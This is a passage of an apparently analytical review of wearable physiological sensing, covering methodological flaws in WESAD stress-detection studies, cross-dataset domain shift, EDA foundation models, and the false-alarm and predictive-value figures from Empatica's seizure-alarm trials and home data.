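One of the highest scores on WESAD comes from a 2024 preprint by Darwish, Salem and colleagues, *Evaluating the Potential of Wearable Technology in Early Stress Detection*. They used heart, EDA and breathing signals from the chest strap, trained a separate classifier on each, and combined the three outputs. They took their labels from a questionnaire instead of the phases of the experiment, counting "not at all" stressed as no stress and every other answer, including "a little bit", as stress.

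They tried windows of different lengths and overlaps. The table gives the best average accuracy they got with each combination, using simple statistics of the signals over time.

| Arrangement of windows | EDA alone | Three signals combined |
|---|---|---|
| Signal not cut into windows | 68.75% | 74.17% |
| No overlap (120 seconds for EDA, 210 for the combination) | 86.79% | 91.67% |
| 390 seconds, starting every 210 | 92.35% | 94.70% |
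| 300 seconds, starting every 10 | 99.84% | 99.96% |

In the last row, neighbouring windows share 290 of their 300 seconds. The window length alone can't explain the score, because Darwish and colleagues also tried 300-second windows without overlap, and no arrangement without overlap scored above 91.67%.

The 99.96% comes from four-fold cross-validation, which divides the windows into four parts and tests on each part after training on the other three. Darwish and colleagues don't mention keeping each person's windows together. If they assigned windows to the four parts at random, about 94% of test windows had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A classifier could then do very well by finding the most similar training window and copying its label. For breathing, the most accurate classifier was k-nearest neighbours, which works essentially this way.

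Test data may also have leaked into training in other ways. The team scaled the features, selected the most useful ones and generated artificial examples to balance the two classes, but doesn't say whether it did this separately within each training set. It also tried ten classifiers, 31 ways of cutting the signal and eight values for the number of folds, which makes 2,480 combinations for each signal and type of feature. The headline figure is the best result among them. Choosing the best result probably matters little for the 99.96%, given the overlap, but it inflates the 91.67%.

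Darwish and colleagues compare their result with the 81.62% that another team got using the same three signals, and they describe the conditions as analogous. But the other team tested on people left out of training, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

The 99.96% figure shows that a classifier can fill in missing labels almost perfectly when most of the same recording is already labelled, which could save time for a researcher annotating old data. It is little evidence of how well the classifier would work for a train driver wearing the strap for the first time, or for the same student on another day. Darwish and colleagues nevertheless recommend the 300-second windows with a 10-second step for "online" use. Overlapping windows are sensible in a live device because they give a new answer every ten seconds, but nobody should expect those answers to be 99.96% accurate.

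### The person hidden by the average

In the earlier example, fourteen people have 94.5% accuracy and one has 27%. Their average is 90%, the same as if all fifteen had 90%. The system is dangerous for one wearer in fifteen, but readers can't see this in a paper that reports only the average. Oliver and Dakshit report only averages over people. Liu and Ning weight each person equally, which stops long recordings from dominating, but the result is still an average.

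*An Improved Subject-Independent Stress Detection Model Applied to Consumer-grade Wearable Devices* mentions earlier work that found significant variation in accuracy between people. *Analysing the Performance of Stress Detection Models on Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices* (2022) calculates balanced accuracy for each of 35 participants in three datasets. It then compares two types of model using the scores of five algorithms for each person, and describes the outputs as independent. But the 175 scores come from only 35 people, and if one algorithm does poorly on someone, the other four probably will too. Liu and Ning handle this better by testing the difference between methods within each person.

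A useful report on an alarm would list, for each participant, the hours worn, the hours of usable signal, the number of real events, the number detected and the false alarms per 24 hours. The counts matter because a sensitivity of 50% could mean one missed event out of two or 20 out of 40. The lowest individual score in a small study is partly bad luck, and readers can't judge how much without knowing how many events it is based on.

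Confidence intervals should also treat the person as the unit. One method, the cluster bootstrap, draws fifteen people at random from the fifteen, allowing repeats, keeps all the windows of each person drawn, and recalculates the average. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For the group in the example, this gives about 81% to 95%, whereas treating all 1,473 windows as independent gives 88.5% to 91.5%. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow with so few people. It also covers only the average and can't account for kinds of wearers who weren't in the study.

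The report should also give the lowest results. If the lowest sensitivity among fifteen participants was 60%, then by the same bound, sensitivity could be below 60% for up to 18% of similar users, at 95% confidence. A buyer can act on this more easily than on an average, for instance by trying the device on each worker before relying on it.

### What small studies can show

Researchers can reasonably use a small study to find out whether something is possible at all. Recruiting 299 people to test a sensor that might not work would waste money and their time. A laboratory study of fifteen people can reveal loose straps, confusing instructions and missing data before anyone pays for a larger trial. It can also answer some scientific questions convincingly, because each person serves as their own comparison.

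| Claim | What fifteen people can show |
|---|---|
| The signal usually changes under stress | Strong evidence. If it rises in all fifteen, the chance of such a uniform result from a useless signal is about 1 in 16,000 |
| The system fails many people | Good evidence. If it fails five of fifteen, it probably fails at least 14% of similar users |
| The system works for women | Almost nothing in WESAD, which has three. If it fails none of them, it could still fail 63% |
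| False alarms are rare | Very little. WESAD's windows without stress add up to 9.6 hours, so even with no false alarms the true rate could be 7.5 per 24 hours |

The last row assumes that false alarms occur independently, and the bound is higher if they tend to come from the same few people.

Small studies are therefore better for rejecting a system than for approving it. A manufacturer has good reason to stop or redesign after five failures among fifteen people, and to run a larger study after none. Before the larger study begins, the manufacturer should finalize every feature, setting and threshold, and choose the number of participants based on the failure rate it needs to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% would take at least 59 new people, and more if the system fails for any of them.

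## Does accuracy survive outside the laboratory, and does more data help?

A test on 59 new people is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in daily use if all of them sit in a laboratory. Domain shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. New people, devices, tasks and surroundings can all cause it, and leaving the laboratory usually changes several at once.

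Outside the laboratory, movement disturbs the sensors, and heat and effort cause sweating. Causes of arousal that an experimenter would present one at a time also occur together, so a driver may be hot, late and annoyed. Stress is also rarer. *Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models* (Benchekroun, Velmovitsky and colleagues, 2023) compared a laboratory dataset in which 43% of windows counted as stress with a daily-life dataset in which 6.6% did. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a larger share of the alarms would be false in daily life.

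The daily recordings also lasted much longer than the laboratory sessions, at two weeks compared with 45 minutes. In *Continuous Stress Detection Using Wearable Sensors in Real Life* (Can, Chalabianloo and colleagues, 2019), the Samsung watches ran for at most four hours with all sensors on, so their batteries would run out by the middle of an eight-hour shift. The Empatica E4's battery lasted more than 48 hours.

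The usual range of the signal also changes outside the laboratory. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, compared 29 public datasets and found more EDA readings near 0 µS in studies of everyday stress than in studies that provoked stress. They suggest this is because daily life has fewer arousing moments, but loose wristbands would produce the same pattern.

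### Exercise as a source of false alarms

*Electrodermal Activity as a Unimodal Signal for Aerobic Exercise Detection* (Krishna, Sankar and Ghiasi, 2026) uses data from 27 healthy adults who wore an E4 while riding a stationary bicycle for about 35 minutes. The first two minutes of each ride counted as rest, and three minutes from the 26th minute onwards, when the riders were pedalling fastest or had just stopped, counted as exercise. Using EDA alone, the best classifier distinguished rest from exercise in people left out of training with an average F1 of 0.91, and it detected 96% of the exercise stretches.

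The same team ran nearly the same analysis to distinguish stress from rest, using stress sessions from the same public dataset, and the best F1 was again 0.91. Each analysis selected eight features, and they shared five: the average tonic level, how lopsided and how peaked the distribution of readings is, the number of responses per minute, and the height of the largest response. A detector that treats frequent, large responses as stress will probably also label a hard bicycle ride as stress. Krishna and colleagues did not run their stress classifier on the cycling data, which would have shown how often this happens.

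The 0.91 for exercise needs some caution because the classifier may have partly detected how long the wristband had been on. The "rest" stretch came at the start of the recording, when dry electrodes tend to read low, and people were already pedalling then, though without resistance. Every exercise stretch came 26 minutes in, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sweating builds up with time. They also chose the features using all 27 people. These problems weaken the claim that EDA can recognise exercise, but they don't make a stress alarm more reliable, because its wearers will also warm up and sweat more as a shift goes on.

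Telling stress from exertion was harder than telling either from rest. When the classifiers had to choose between stress, steady aerobic exercise and short, intense anaerobic effort, the best accuracy was 70%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Anaerobic effort overlapped with both other states. This is a problem for firefighting, which Krishna and colleagues suggest as one possible use, because the work includes sprinting up stairs with heavy equipment.

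Movement data can help a classifier distinguish stress from physical activity. Benchekroun and colleagues cite a wrist device whose accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when its classifier also received data on the wearer's activity. But each prediction covered 20 minutes, which suits a stress diary much better than an alarm. Movement data also can't show whether someone who is running is frightened.

### Training on some studies and testing on another

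Researchers can measure domain shift by training a classifier on one study and testing it on another. Liu and Ning did this with five EDA datasets, which together hold 9,751 half-minute windows from 95 people. They first ran leave-one-subject-out tests within each dataset. Then they held out a whole dataset for testing and trained on one, two or all four of the others. The table gives the MCC of their random forest.

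| Dataset tested | What people did | People | Share of stress | Trained on the same dataset | Best single other dataset | Best pair of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Speech and mental arithmetic | 15 | 22% | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| AffectiveROAD | Driving in traffic | 9 | 55% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Neuro | Physical, mental and emotional tasks | 20 | 47% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| EmpaticaE4Stress | Simulated office work | 29 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
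| MAUS | Memory task | 22 | 67% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Accuracy is easier to interpret than MCC. If half the windows are stressful and the classifier labels the same fraction, a, of each class correctly, its MCC is 2a − 1. An MCC of 0.74 then corresponds to 87% accuracy, and 0.33 to about 67%.

The random forest's MCC on WESAD fell from 0.739 to 0.197 when it was trained on the other four datasets, or from about 87% accuracy to 60% on the same scale. The best neural network, a BiLSTM, which processes each window forwards and backwards, fell from 0.757 to 0.148. AffectiveROAD had the smallest losses, from 0.424 to 0.326 for the random forest and from 0.390 to 0.337 for the BiLSTM. Outside training data thus worked worst on WESAD, the dataset behind most of the field's high scores. Much of what classifiers learn from WESAD is probably specific to its speech test, its fixed phases or its students.

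Some of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold. Stress makes up 58% of the windows in the other four datasets but 22% in WESAD, so a classifier trained on the four is likely to label too many windows as stress. One model trained on MAUS ranked WESAD's windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.830, but its specificity was 0.034, so it would have raised an alarm in nearly every calm window. Liu and Ning suggest that moving the threshold could correct much of this error. A developer would need recordings from the new setting to choose a better threshold.

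Pooling all four datasets gave worse results than using the best single one, but the comparison is biased towards the single dataset because Liu and Ning could identify the best source only by testing each on the labelled target data, which a developer entering a new workplace wouldn't have. A bad guess can give very poor results. A BiLSTM trained on MAUS and EmpaticaE4Stress scored −0.49 on WESAD, so it tended to reverse the calm and stressed labels. Pooling avoided the worst mismatches. For random forests, training one forest per dataset and averaging their outputs worked even better.

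Liu and Ning also found that AffectiveROAD and EmpaticaE4Stress were each other's best single source, which they attribute to both datasets resembling everyday life. The result could equally be due to both studies using the E4, or to more than half the windows in both being stressful. EmpaticaE4Stress is also less like everyday life than "simulated office work" suggests. Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026), in *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, describe it as a controlled laboratory session in which people built Lego models, counted backwards and presented their CVs.

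Calza-Metre and Borzì avoided differences in hardware by using only recordings from the E4 wristband. They trained classifiers on all the wristband's signals from WESAD, AffectiveROAD, EmpaticaE4Stress and VerBIO, a study of public speaking. Their neural network had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.96 on new people from the same dataset. F1 fell by 21% on average when they tested it on other datasets, so different hardware can't fully explain the losses between studies.

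Different definitions of stress may explain some of the errors across datasets. In both AffectiveROAD and VerBIO, observers rated stress from 0 to 1. Calza-Metre and Borzì counted a window as stress if its rating was above 0.75 in AffectiveROAD, but from 0.20 upwards in VerBIO. They chose these cut-offs to leave enough examples of both classes, which is sensible within each dataset. But a rating of 0.5 then means "calm" in AffectiveROAD and "stress" in VerBIO, so even a perfect estimate of the rating would seem wrong in one of them. An employer would have the same problem if the level of stress that matters on site differed from the level the developer had labelled as stress.

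### Simple models and neural networks

Classifiers that used hand-designed features did best in Liu and Ning's benchmark, though their lead within datasets was small. The two best tree-based methods averaged MCCs of 0.439 and 0.437, compared with 0.425 for the best neural network. Making the networks deeper did not help, and some of the deeper ones labelled almost everything as stress. Liu and Ning did not tune either kind of model, so tuning could change the order. Calza-Metre and Borzì found neural networks slightly ahead within datasets, with F1 for the simpler models ranging from 0.69 to 0.95.

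The difference was clearer between datasets. The random forest beat the BiLSTM by an average of 0.077 when Liu and Ning trained on one other dataset and 0.055 when they trained on two. The two models were about level when trained on all four datasets pooled. Calza-Metre and Borzì also report larger losses for neural networks. For a safety use, a small advantage on familiar data doesn't justify a larger drop at a new site.

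### Fine-tuning with local data

Liu and Ning fine-tuned the BiLSTM trained on four datasets by training it further on labelled recordings from the fifth, then tested it on a person left out of both rounds of training. Fine-tuning raised its average MCC from 0.217 to 0.407. A BiLSTM trained only on people from the fifth dataset scored 0.411, and the difference between this network and the fine-tuned one was not statistically significant.

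Liu and Ning take the recovery as evidence that the network had already learned patterns related to stress and needed only some adjustment. This is possible, but the fine-tuned network did no better than one that had never been trained on data from the other four studies, so the local recordings could explain the entire recovery. The earlier training might still usefully reduce how much local data a network needs. Liu and Ning always used everyone available, so testing this would mean repeating the experiment with local groups of increasing size, starting with five people, then ten.

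That meant eight to 28 local people for each test, with roughly 10 to 25 hours of labelled signal. A railway company could collect this much, but it would have to record its own drivers in both states and decide what to label as stress or fatigue. It would also need other drivers for testing, because the old test results don't apply to a fine-tuned classifier. The MCC of 0.41 after fine-tuning corresponds to about 70% accuracy when the two states are equally common. Even that figure depends on scaling the signal over the whole recording, which a live device can't do.

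### Stress detection in daily life

Benchekroun and colleagues directly tested whether accuracy in the laboratory carries over to daily life, using heart rate variability instead of EDA. Their laboratory data came from 68 healthy people who relaxed, did Stroop and arithmetic tasks, and then recovered, while electrodes recorded their heartbeats. The daily data came from 25 people in Ontario who wore an E4 for two weeks and answered a stress questionnaire about every three hours. The researchers calculated 61 features for each five-minute window and trained a random forest and a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features.

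| Training data | Test data | Random forest, F1 for both classes | Random forest, F1 for stress | Logistic regression, F1 for both classes | Logistic regression, F1 for stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | New people, laboratory | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Laboratory | New people, daily life | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Daily life | New people, daily life | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

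The random forest's F1 for stress fell from 0.58 to 0.41, while its F1 for calm windows rose from 0.68 to 0.85. The researchers conclude that the model generalises well, because its average F1 stayed at 0.63. But calm windows are far more common in daily life, and F1 tends to rise for a class as it becomes more common. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common stress is, fell from 0.70 to 0.65.

The published specificity of the random forest in daily life is 0.41, which can't be correct. A classifier that recognised only 41% of calm windows could have an F1 for calm of at most 0.58, but the published F1 is 0.85. The 0.41 fits the other results if it is actually the sensitivity. In that case, the classifier detected about 41% of stressful windows and correctly classified about 83% of calm ones. With stress in 6.6% of windows, it would produce about 46 false alarms per 24 hours of wear, and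 only about one alarm in seven would be correct. These estimates are rough because the published F1 for stress implies that stress made up more than 6.6% of the scored windows, perhaps because the researchers averaged over people.

Training on other people's daily recordings worked better than training on the laboratory data, as it did in Liu and Ning's benchmark. But it is unclear which difference between the two studies lowered accuracy, because the sensor, the people, the kind of stress and the source of the labels all changed together. One questionnaire also supplied the label for up to 36 consecutive windows.

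Can and colleagues avoided long gaps between labels by taking them from a timetable. They recorded 21 students at a nine-day programming camp in Istanbul and trained classifiers to tell free time, lectures and contests apart. With heart, EDA and movement data from the E4, the best classifier, a small neural network, reached 92% accuracy. When the researchers used the students' own stress ratings as labels instead, the same network reached 69%, and the best of the six classifiers reached 78%. The correlation between the timetable labels and the ratings was only 0.356.

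The 92% is therefore mostly evidence that wristband data can reveal what someone is doing. Students sit still in a contest and can walk around in their free time, and adding movement data to EDA raised the network's accuracy from 69% to 82%. Although recording lasted nine days, the E4 accuracies in the comparison between timetable and ratings are all multiples of 1/51, so each seems to be based on only 51 sessions. For their general model, which they call person-independent, Can and colleagues divided the sessions without regard to who had worn the device, so most tested students probably had other sessions in the training data.

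Both studies also used training data from outside the laboratory, and their results depended heavily on the labels. In an older study that Benchekroun and colleagues cite, a classifier using heart and breathing signals was 90% accurate with 24 people in the laboratory, but 72% accurate with 20 people during a week of daily life.

### A foundation model for EDA

Labelling recordings is expensive, but unlabelled recordings are plentiful. A foundation model is a network trained on a large, mostly unlabelled collection so that developers can adapt it to many tasks with fewer labels. Training one on thousands of hours of EDA from everyday life might make it work better for new people and places.

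Alchieri and colleagues built a network called UME. They gathered almost 23,000 hours of EDA from 731 people across 29 datasets, and used 20 of those datasets, all recorded with the E4, for the initial training. They used a method called contrastive learning, in which software distorts each one-minute window in two different ways, for instance by stretching it or imitating a loose sensor. The network is trained to give both versions similar internal descriptions and to give other windows different ones. The trained network condenses each window into 64 numbers, which a classifier can use in place of hand-designed features.

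The 20,674 hours of training data come from 436 people, and three datasets with 43 people between them supply two-thirds of the hours. One sleep study of 16 people supplies 41%. The network was therefore trained mostly on many hours from a few people, which limited how much it could learn about differences between people.

Alchieri and colleagues tested UME on nine other datasets. They trained a logistic regression on each of three inputs: UME's 64 numbers, 12 simple features such as the average and the maximum, and 45 features designed for EDA. They also fine-tuned UME on each task. The table gives balanced accuracy for new people, where guessing would score about 0.50. The last four tasks used Shimmer sensors, which were absent from UME's initial training.

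| Task and dataset | 12 simple features | 45 EDA features | UME, not fine-tuned | UME, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep or awake (DREAMT) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Asleep or awake (HeartS) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Mental task or relaxing (USILaughs) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| High or low arousal (WESAD) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Stressed or calm in daily life (HHISS) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
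| Artefact or clean signal (EDABE) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Relaxing or watching a video (Multi-physio) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| High or low arousal (Amigos) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Liked a video or not (Amigos) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

UME beat the 12 simple features in 14 of 15 comparisons, including six on later data from familiar people. Its advantage over the features that EDA researchers already use is about one point without fine-tuning and four points with it. In the one task about stress in everyday life, the hand-designed features beat both versions of UME. Mantis, a general time-series model, also averaged 0.67 on new people without fine-tuning, so specialising in EDA greatly reduced the computation needed to run the model but hardly improved its accuracy.

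Even for these results, Alchieri and colleagues trained the final classifier for each task on labelled data from other people in the same dataset, as Liu and Ning did when fine-tuning. The tests therefore don't show how well UME would work at a site with no labelled recordings. The published comparison also leaves to an appendix the tasks on which no method clearly beat guessing, so its averages describe the easier tasks.

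The results on Shimmer sensors are encouraging, since UME beat both sets of hand-designed features in four of five comparisons. But the people and the task changed along with the device, as Alchieri and colleagues point out. A fair test of the device's effect would have the same people wear an E4 and a Shimmer at the same time.

UME's performance improved as its training data grew, but Alchieri and colleagues doubt that a much larger collection would solve the problem. They think all the methods are close to the limit of how well EDA can predict these labels, and that cleaner signals, better labels and information about context would help more. Very different methods scored similarly, which supports their view. None of the tasks involved a seizure, a collapse or a lapse of attention at work, and the data-sharing terms restrict decisions about individuals and mostly exclude clinical use.

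### Larger models of pulse and movement

Models for other signals have been trained on far more data. Alchieri and colleagues list an Apple model from 2024 trained on about 300,000 hours of PPG from 141,000 people, and a Google model from the same year trained on about 40 million hours of several signals, including EDA, from 165,000 people. Both companies kept the data and the models private, so outsiders can't test the models on a new group of workers or patients.

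The Google model also works with summaries such as the average heart rate in each minute. These may be enough to estimate someone's fitness or recognise a long walk. But a convulsion often lasts only a minute or two, so it would fill one or two data points. Averaging would remove the rhythm of the jerking, and more hours of such data can't restore it.

The newest models are mostly designed for health predictions instead of alarms. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) introduces SensorFM, which is meant to predict many health outcomes and supply its results to an automated health coach.

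*Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026) describes StepFM, a movement model initially trained on wrist recordings from an American health survey. One test changed the sensor position by using waist recordings from an earlier round of the survey. StepFM's average AUROC for health conditions was 0.684, slightly higher than the 0.664 of the best competing model, but it would still rank a healthy person above an ill one almost a third of the time.

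*Inertia-1* (2026) comes closest to testing a safety-relevant event, in a study of movement models that used more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data. Its 15 test datasets include some on freezing of gait, in which people with Parkinson's disease suddenly can't move their feet and may fall. Movement is a promising signal because freezing changes how the body moves, which stress doesn't always do. To judge a freezing alarm, a doctor would still need to know its sensitivity in patients it wasn't trained on and its false alarm rate over whole days that include sitting, cooking and waiting for a bus.

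Large collections of recordings from ordinary wear could help measure the false-alarm rate even without labels, because emergencies are so rare in the general population that almost every alarm would be false. A company with 40 million hours of raw recordings could run a finished alarm over them and count how often it sounded. At one false alarm per 100 days of wear, it would find nearly 17,000, enough to show which people, activities and weather account for most of the false alarms. To measure missed emergencies, the company would still have to record people who have them.

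## How often is an alarm right in the best-tested device?

Manufacturers have tested finished seizure alarms during real seizures, but developers of stress and fatigue detectors have rarely done equivalent tests. The best-tested alarm is a wristband from Empatica, the company that made the E4. It uses EDA and movement to detect most convulsive (tonic–clonic) seizures, but most of its alarms are false, mainly because these seizures are rare even among people with epilepsy.

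### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a wearer has r seizures a day on average, the device detects a share S of them, and it raises F false alarms a day. The device then raises rS true alarms a day, so its positive predictive value is

PPV = rS / (rS + F)

For half of a detector's alarms to be right, false alarms must be as rare as detected seizures. That is hard to achieve for someone who has few seizures. Sam, a 17-year-old patient described by Donner (2024), has about two tonic–clonic seizures a year. If he wore a detector day and night, and it had a sensitivity of 95% and one false alarm every four days, it would give him about two true alarms a year and 91 false ones.

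The table shows the share of alarms that would be right for different wearers, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Seizure frequency | 0.08 false alarms a day | 0.25 false alarms a day | 1 false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | 6% | 2% | 0.5% |
| One a month | 28% | 11% | 3% |
| One a week | 63% | 35% | 12% |
| One a day | 92% | 79% | 49% |

Better sensitivity hardly changes these figures. If Sam's detector caught every seizure but still gave a false alarm every four days, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Halving the false alarms would nearly double that share.

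Alarms from the same device can therefore be right most of the time for one patient and almost never for another. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* suggests this is why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges seizure alarms by sensitivity and false alarm rate instead of positive predictive value.

### How Empatica's algorithm works

The wristband's algorithm divides the movement and EDA signals into 10-second windows, with a new window starting every 2.5 seconds. Empatica's researchers began with 160 features, many of them describing the rhythm and irregularity of the signals, and kept 40 because the device has limited computing power. A trained classifier uses these 40 features to estimate the probability of a convulsion, and a separate rule determines whether to raise an alarm.

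EDA helps the classifier tell convulsions from harmless rhythmic movements, such as brushing teeth, because convulsions also tend to cause a surge of sympathetic nerve activity. The researchers trained it on recordings of seizures and of everyday activities that resemble them, including clapping, washing hands and cycling over rough ground.

The algorithm evaluates a new window every 2.5 seconds, or 34,560 a day, so it has to be extremely specific. To raise only one false alarm a day, it must correctly raise no alarm after about 99.997% of the windows without a seizure, a specificity far higher than that of most stress classifiers.

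### The hospital trial

Empatica's main trial took place in epilepsy monitoring units, hospital wards where doctors film patients and record their brain activity with EEG around the clock. Three neurologists independently reviewed the video and EEG without seeing the wristband data or the algorithm's output. An event counted as a convulsion if at least two of them called it one. The algorithm was developed without data from the test patients and frozen before the test.

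The researchers recorded 304 patients but analysed only 152. The FDA asked them to choose one position for the device, and they chose the wrist, which excluded 112 patients who had worn it on the ankle. Another 22 of those excluded were under six years old. Most of the remaining exclusions were due to lost data or faulty equipment. Excluding the ankle recordings makes sense for a product worn on the wrist, but the researchers had not planned to do so when the study began.

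The remaining patients contributed 429 days of recordings, and 36 of them had 66 convulsions between them.

| | Ages 6–20 | Ages 21–63 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 85 | 67 |
| Convulsions detected | 34 of 35 | 31 of 31 |
| Corrected sensitivity (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.85–1.00) | 0.94 (0.89–1.00) |
| False alarms per 24 hours (95% interval) | 1.26 (0.87–1.73) | 0.57 (0.36–0.81) |
| Share of alarms that were right | 14% | 17% |

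The corrected sensitivities are lower than the raw ones because the calculation accounts for several seizures coming from the same person. Both groups met the acceptance limits, which required the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be above 0.70 and the false alarm rate to be below two a day. The false alarm limit is generous, because at two a day someone with one convulsion a month would get about 60 false alarms for each convulsion.

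False alarm rates varied widely between wearers here too. Almost half the patients had no false alarms, but 15% had more than two a day. A few very active children raised the average for their age group. The researchers suggest that games, dancing and shaking dice set off many of these children's alarms. The device missed only one seizure, in a child whose convulsions were mild.

The device's most encouraging results came during rest, when a convulsion is most likely to go unnoticed. It detected 19 of 20 seizures and raised no false alarms in 166 days' worth of resting data. If false alarms occur independently, the true rate could be as high as one in about 190 seven-hour nights, a rate most parents would probably accept. However, software identified the rest periods from the wristband's own movement data, so a restless half-hour would tend to count as activity. A parent whose child sleeps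 badly may therefore get more false alarms than the trial suggests.

On average, alarms came 37 seconds after a seizure started, and seizures lasted 85 seconds. The researchers cite evidence that dangerous changes in breathing, heart rate and blood oxygen can begin roughly 50 to 150 seconds after a seizure starts. A parent in the next room might arrive in time, but a relative across town almost certainly wouldn't.

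### The wristband at home

Alarms look more reliable in monitoring units than they would at home. Patients in these units spend much of their time in or near bed, so they have fewer chances to set off an alarm by accident. Doctors also often reduce patients' medication to record seizures sooner, and more frequent seizures raise the share of alarms that are right. The trial recorded one convulsion for every 6.5 days of monitoring, a far higher rate than most people with epilepsy have at home.

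The largest set of home data appears in a filing that FDA (2024) published when it cleared EpiMonitor, Empatica's newer system. The data cover the low-sensitivity mode, an optional setting that reduces false alarms during light daytime activity. They exclude periods of rest.

| | Ages 6–21 | Over 21 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers | 601 | 843 | 1,444 |
| Convulsions detected | 1,011 of 1,157 | 2,896 of 3,625 | 3,907 of 4,782 |
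| False alarms | 12,808 | 14,308 | 27,116 |
| Days of recording | 37,594 | 56,389 | 93,983 |
| False alarms per 24 hours | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 80% | 82% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 7% | 17% | 13% |

About 13% of the device's alarms were right (3,907 of 31,023), and it caught about 82% of the known convulsions. The device was more sensitive for younger wearers than for adults, but a larger share of the younger group's alarms were false, mostly because they had convulsions less often (one every 32 days of recording, compared with one every 16 days for adults).

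The low-sensitivity mode detected all 17 of the adults' convulsions when Empatica applied it to hospital recordings of active periods, but it missed one in five among adults at home. The 95% interval for the detection rate in adults at home extends down to 0.64, which would have failed the original limit of 0.70. The mode passed because its limit was 0.60, according to MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind Picard to present at the American Epilepsy Society* (2024), the summary of a conference presentation by Empatica and the laboratory.

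The presentation also reports results for the default, high-sensitivity mode, apparently from the same 1,444 people. That mode detected 6,112 of 6,346 convulsions, or 96%, with 0.75 false alarms a day. This implies that only about 5% to 8% of its alarms were right, depending on how much of the recording was rest. Wearers who want to catch more seizures have to accept many more false alarms.

A home convulsion was counted if the device detected it and the wearer or a carer confirmed it, or if somebody logged it by hand. No neurologist watched these seizures on video, so any that the device missed and nobody logged are missing from the data. Suppose 100 convulsions happen, the device detects 80, and people log only five of the 20 it misses. Its measured sensitivity would be 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of 80%.

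Patients often fail to report seizures. Nurse (2026) studied patients whose tonic–clonic seizures were captured during monitoring outside hospital. Nearly half had failed to report at least one, and 15.4% had reported none. Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio (2026), in *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, cite a study in which patients failed to report 85.8% of the seizures they had while asleep, counting all seizure types. A person sleeping alone may wake with no memory of a convulsion and mark a correct alarm as false, which would make the device look less reliable than it is.

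The choice of data may also make the device look better than it is. Empatica counted only months in which people wore the wristband for more than 22 days and either reviewed every alarm or had none. Someone who got so many false alarms that they stopped reviewing them would drop out of the analysis.

The low-sensitivity result has another weakness. Empatica calculated it afterwards from stored recordings, and many of the seizures were in the data because the device had already detected them, probably in its more sensitive default mode. The 82% is therefore partly the share of those seizures that the less sensitive setting would also have caught. That setting probably detects a smaller share of all convulsions.

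### Is an alarm worth having if it is usually wrong?

A carer can reasonably respond to an alarm that has a 13% chance of being right. If seizures at home lasted as long as those in the hospital trial, wearers were convulsing for only about one second in every 20,000 when they were not resting. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the wearer is convulsing rises to about 1 in 8.

Whether that justifies a response depends on the cost of checking. If checking costs C and reaching a real seizure has a benefit of B, responding is worthwhile when

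PPV × B > C

When 13% of alarms are right, responding is worthwhile only if the benefit of attending a real seizure is at least about eight times the burden of checking an alarm. A check by a parent down the hall easily meets that condition, since it takes a minute and may prevent suffocation. The case for responding is weaker if a neighbour has to drive over or a school calls an ambulance each time. Sam's parents get perhaps 50 false alarms per seizure, so even a short check may come to feel pointless to them.

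This calculation assumes that carers keep responding, but alarm fatigue can make them respond less often. The share of seizures in which help arrives is the device's sensitivity multiplied by the share of true alarms that somebody answers. In the hospital trial, the high-sensitivity mode detected 65 of the 66 convulsions with 357 false alarms, while the less sensitive Active mode detected 63 with 113 false alarms. Suppose carers answered every alarm in Active mode but only 95% of those in high-sensitivity mode. The more sensitive mode would then bring help in slightly fewer convulsions, about 62 compared with 63.

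Neither mode raised a false alarm during rest in the trial, so the less sensitive mode had no advantage then, and it took about five seconds longer to sound. It makes sense to use the high-sensitivity mode for sleep and the less sensitive one for active parts of the day, although the wearer has to remember to switch back before bed.

Another partial remedy is to let the wearer cancel a false alarm quickly, which *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management* describes as an important way to reduce the burden. This works for someone who set off the alarm by brushing their teeth, but if the system waits for a cancellation before it calls anyone, it delays help for a person who is convulsing.

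A study's average false-alarm rate can leave out people who stopped using the device because of its false alarms. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* describes a field study in which another wristband, Epi-Care, averaged only 0.1 false alarms a day. That average excluded four patients who had stopped using the wristband because of frequent false alarms.

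The news summary *Mixed Results for Wearable Device's Seizure Detection* describes a publicly funded hospital study in Montreal, led by Amirhossein Jahani, in which 72 patients wore Empatica's Embrace2 in Active mode for a total of 373 days. The device detected all 16 tonic–clonic seizures that occurred while it was worn and working. It also raised 29 false alarms, so about 36% of its alarms were right.

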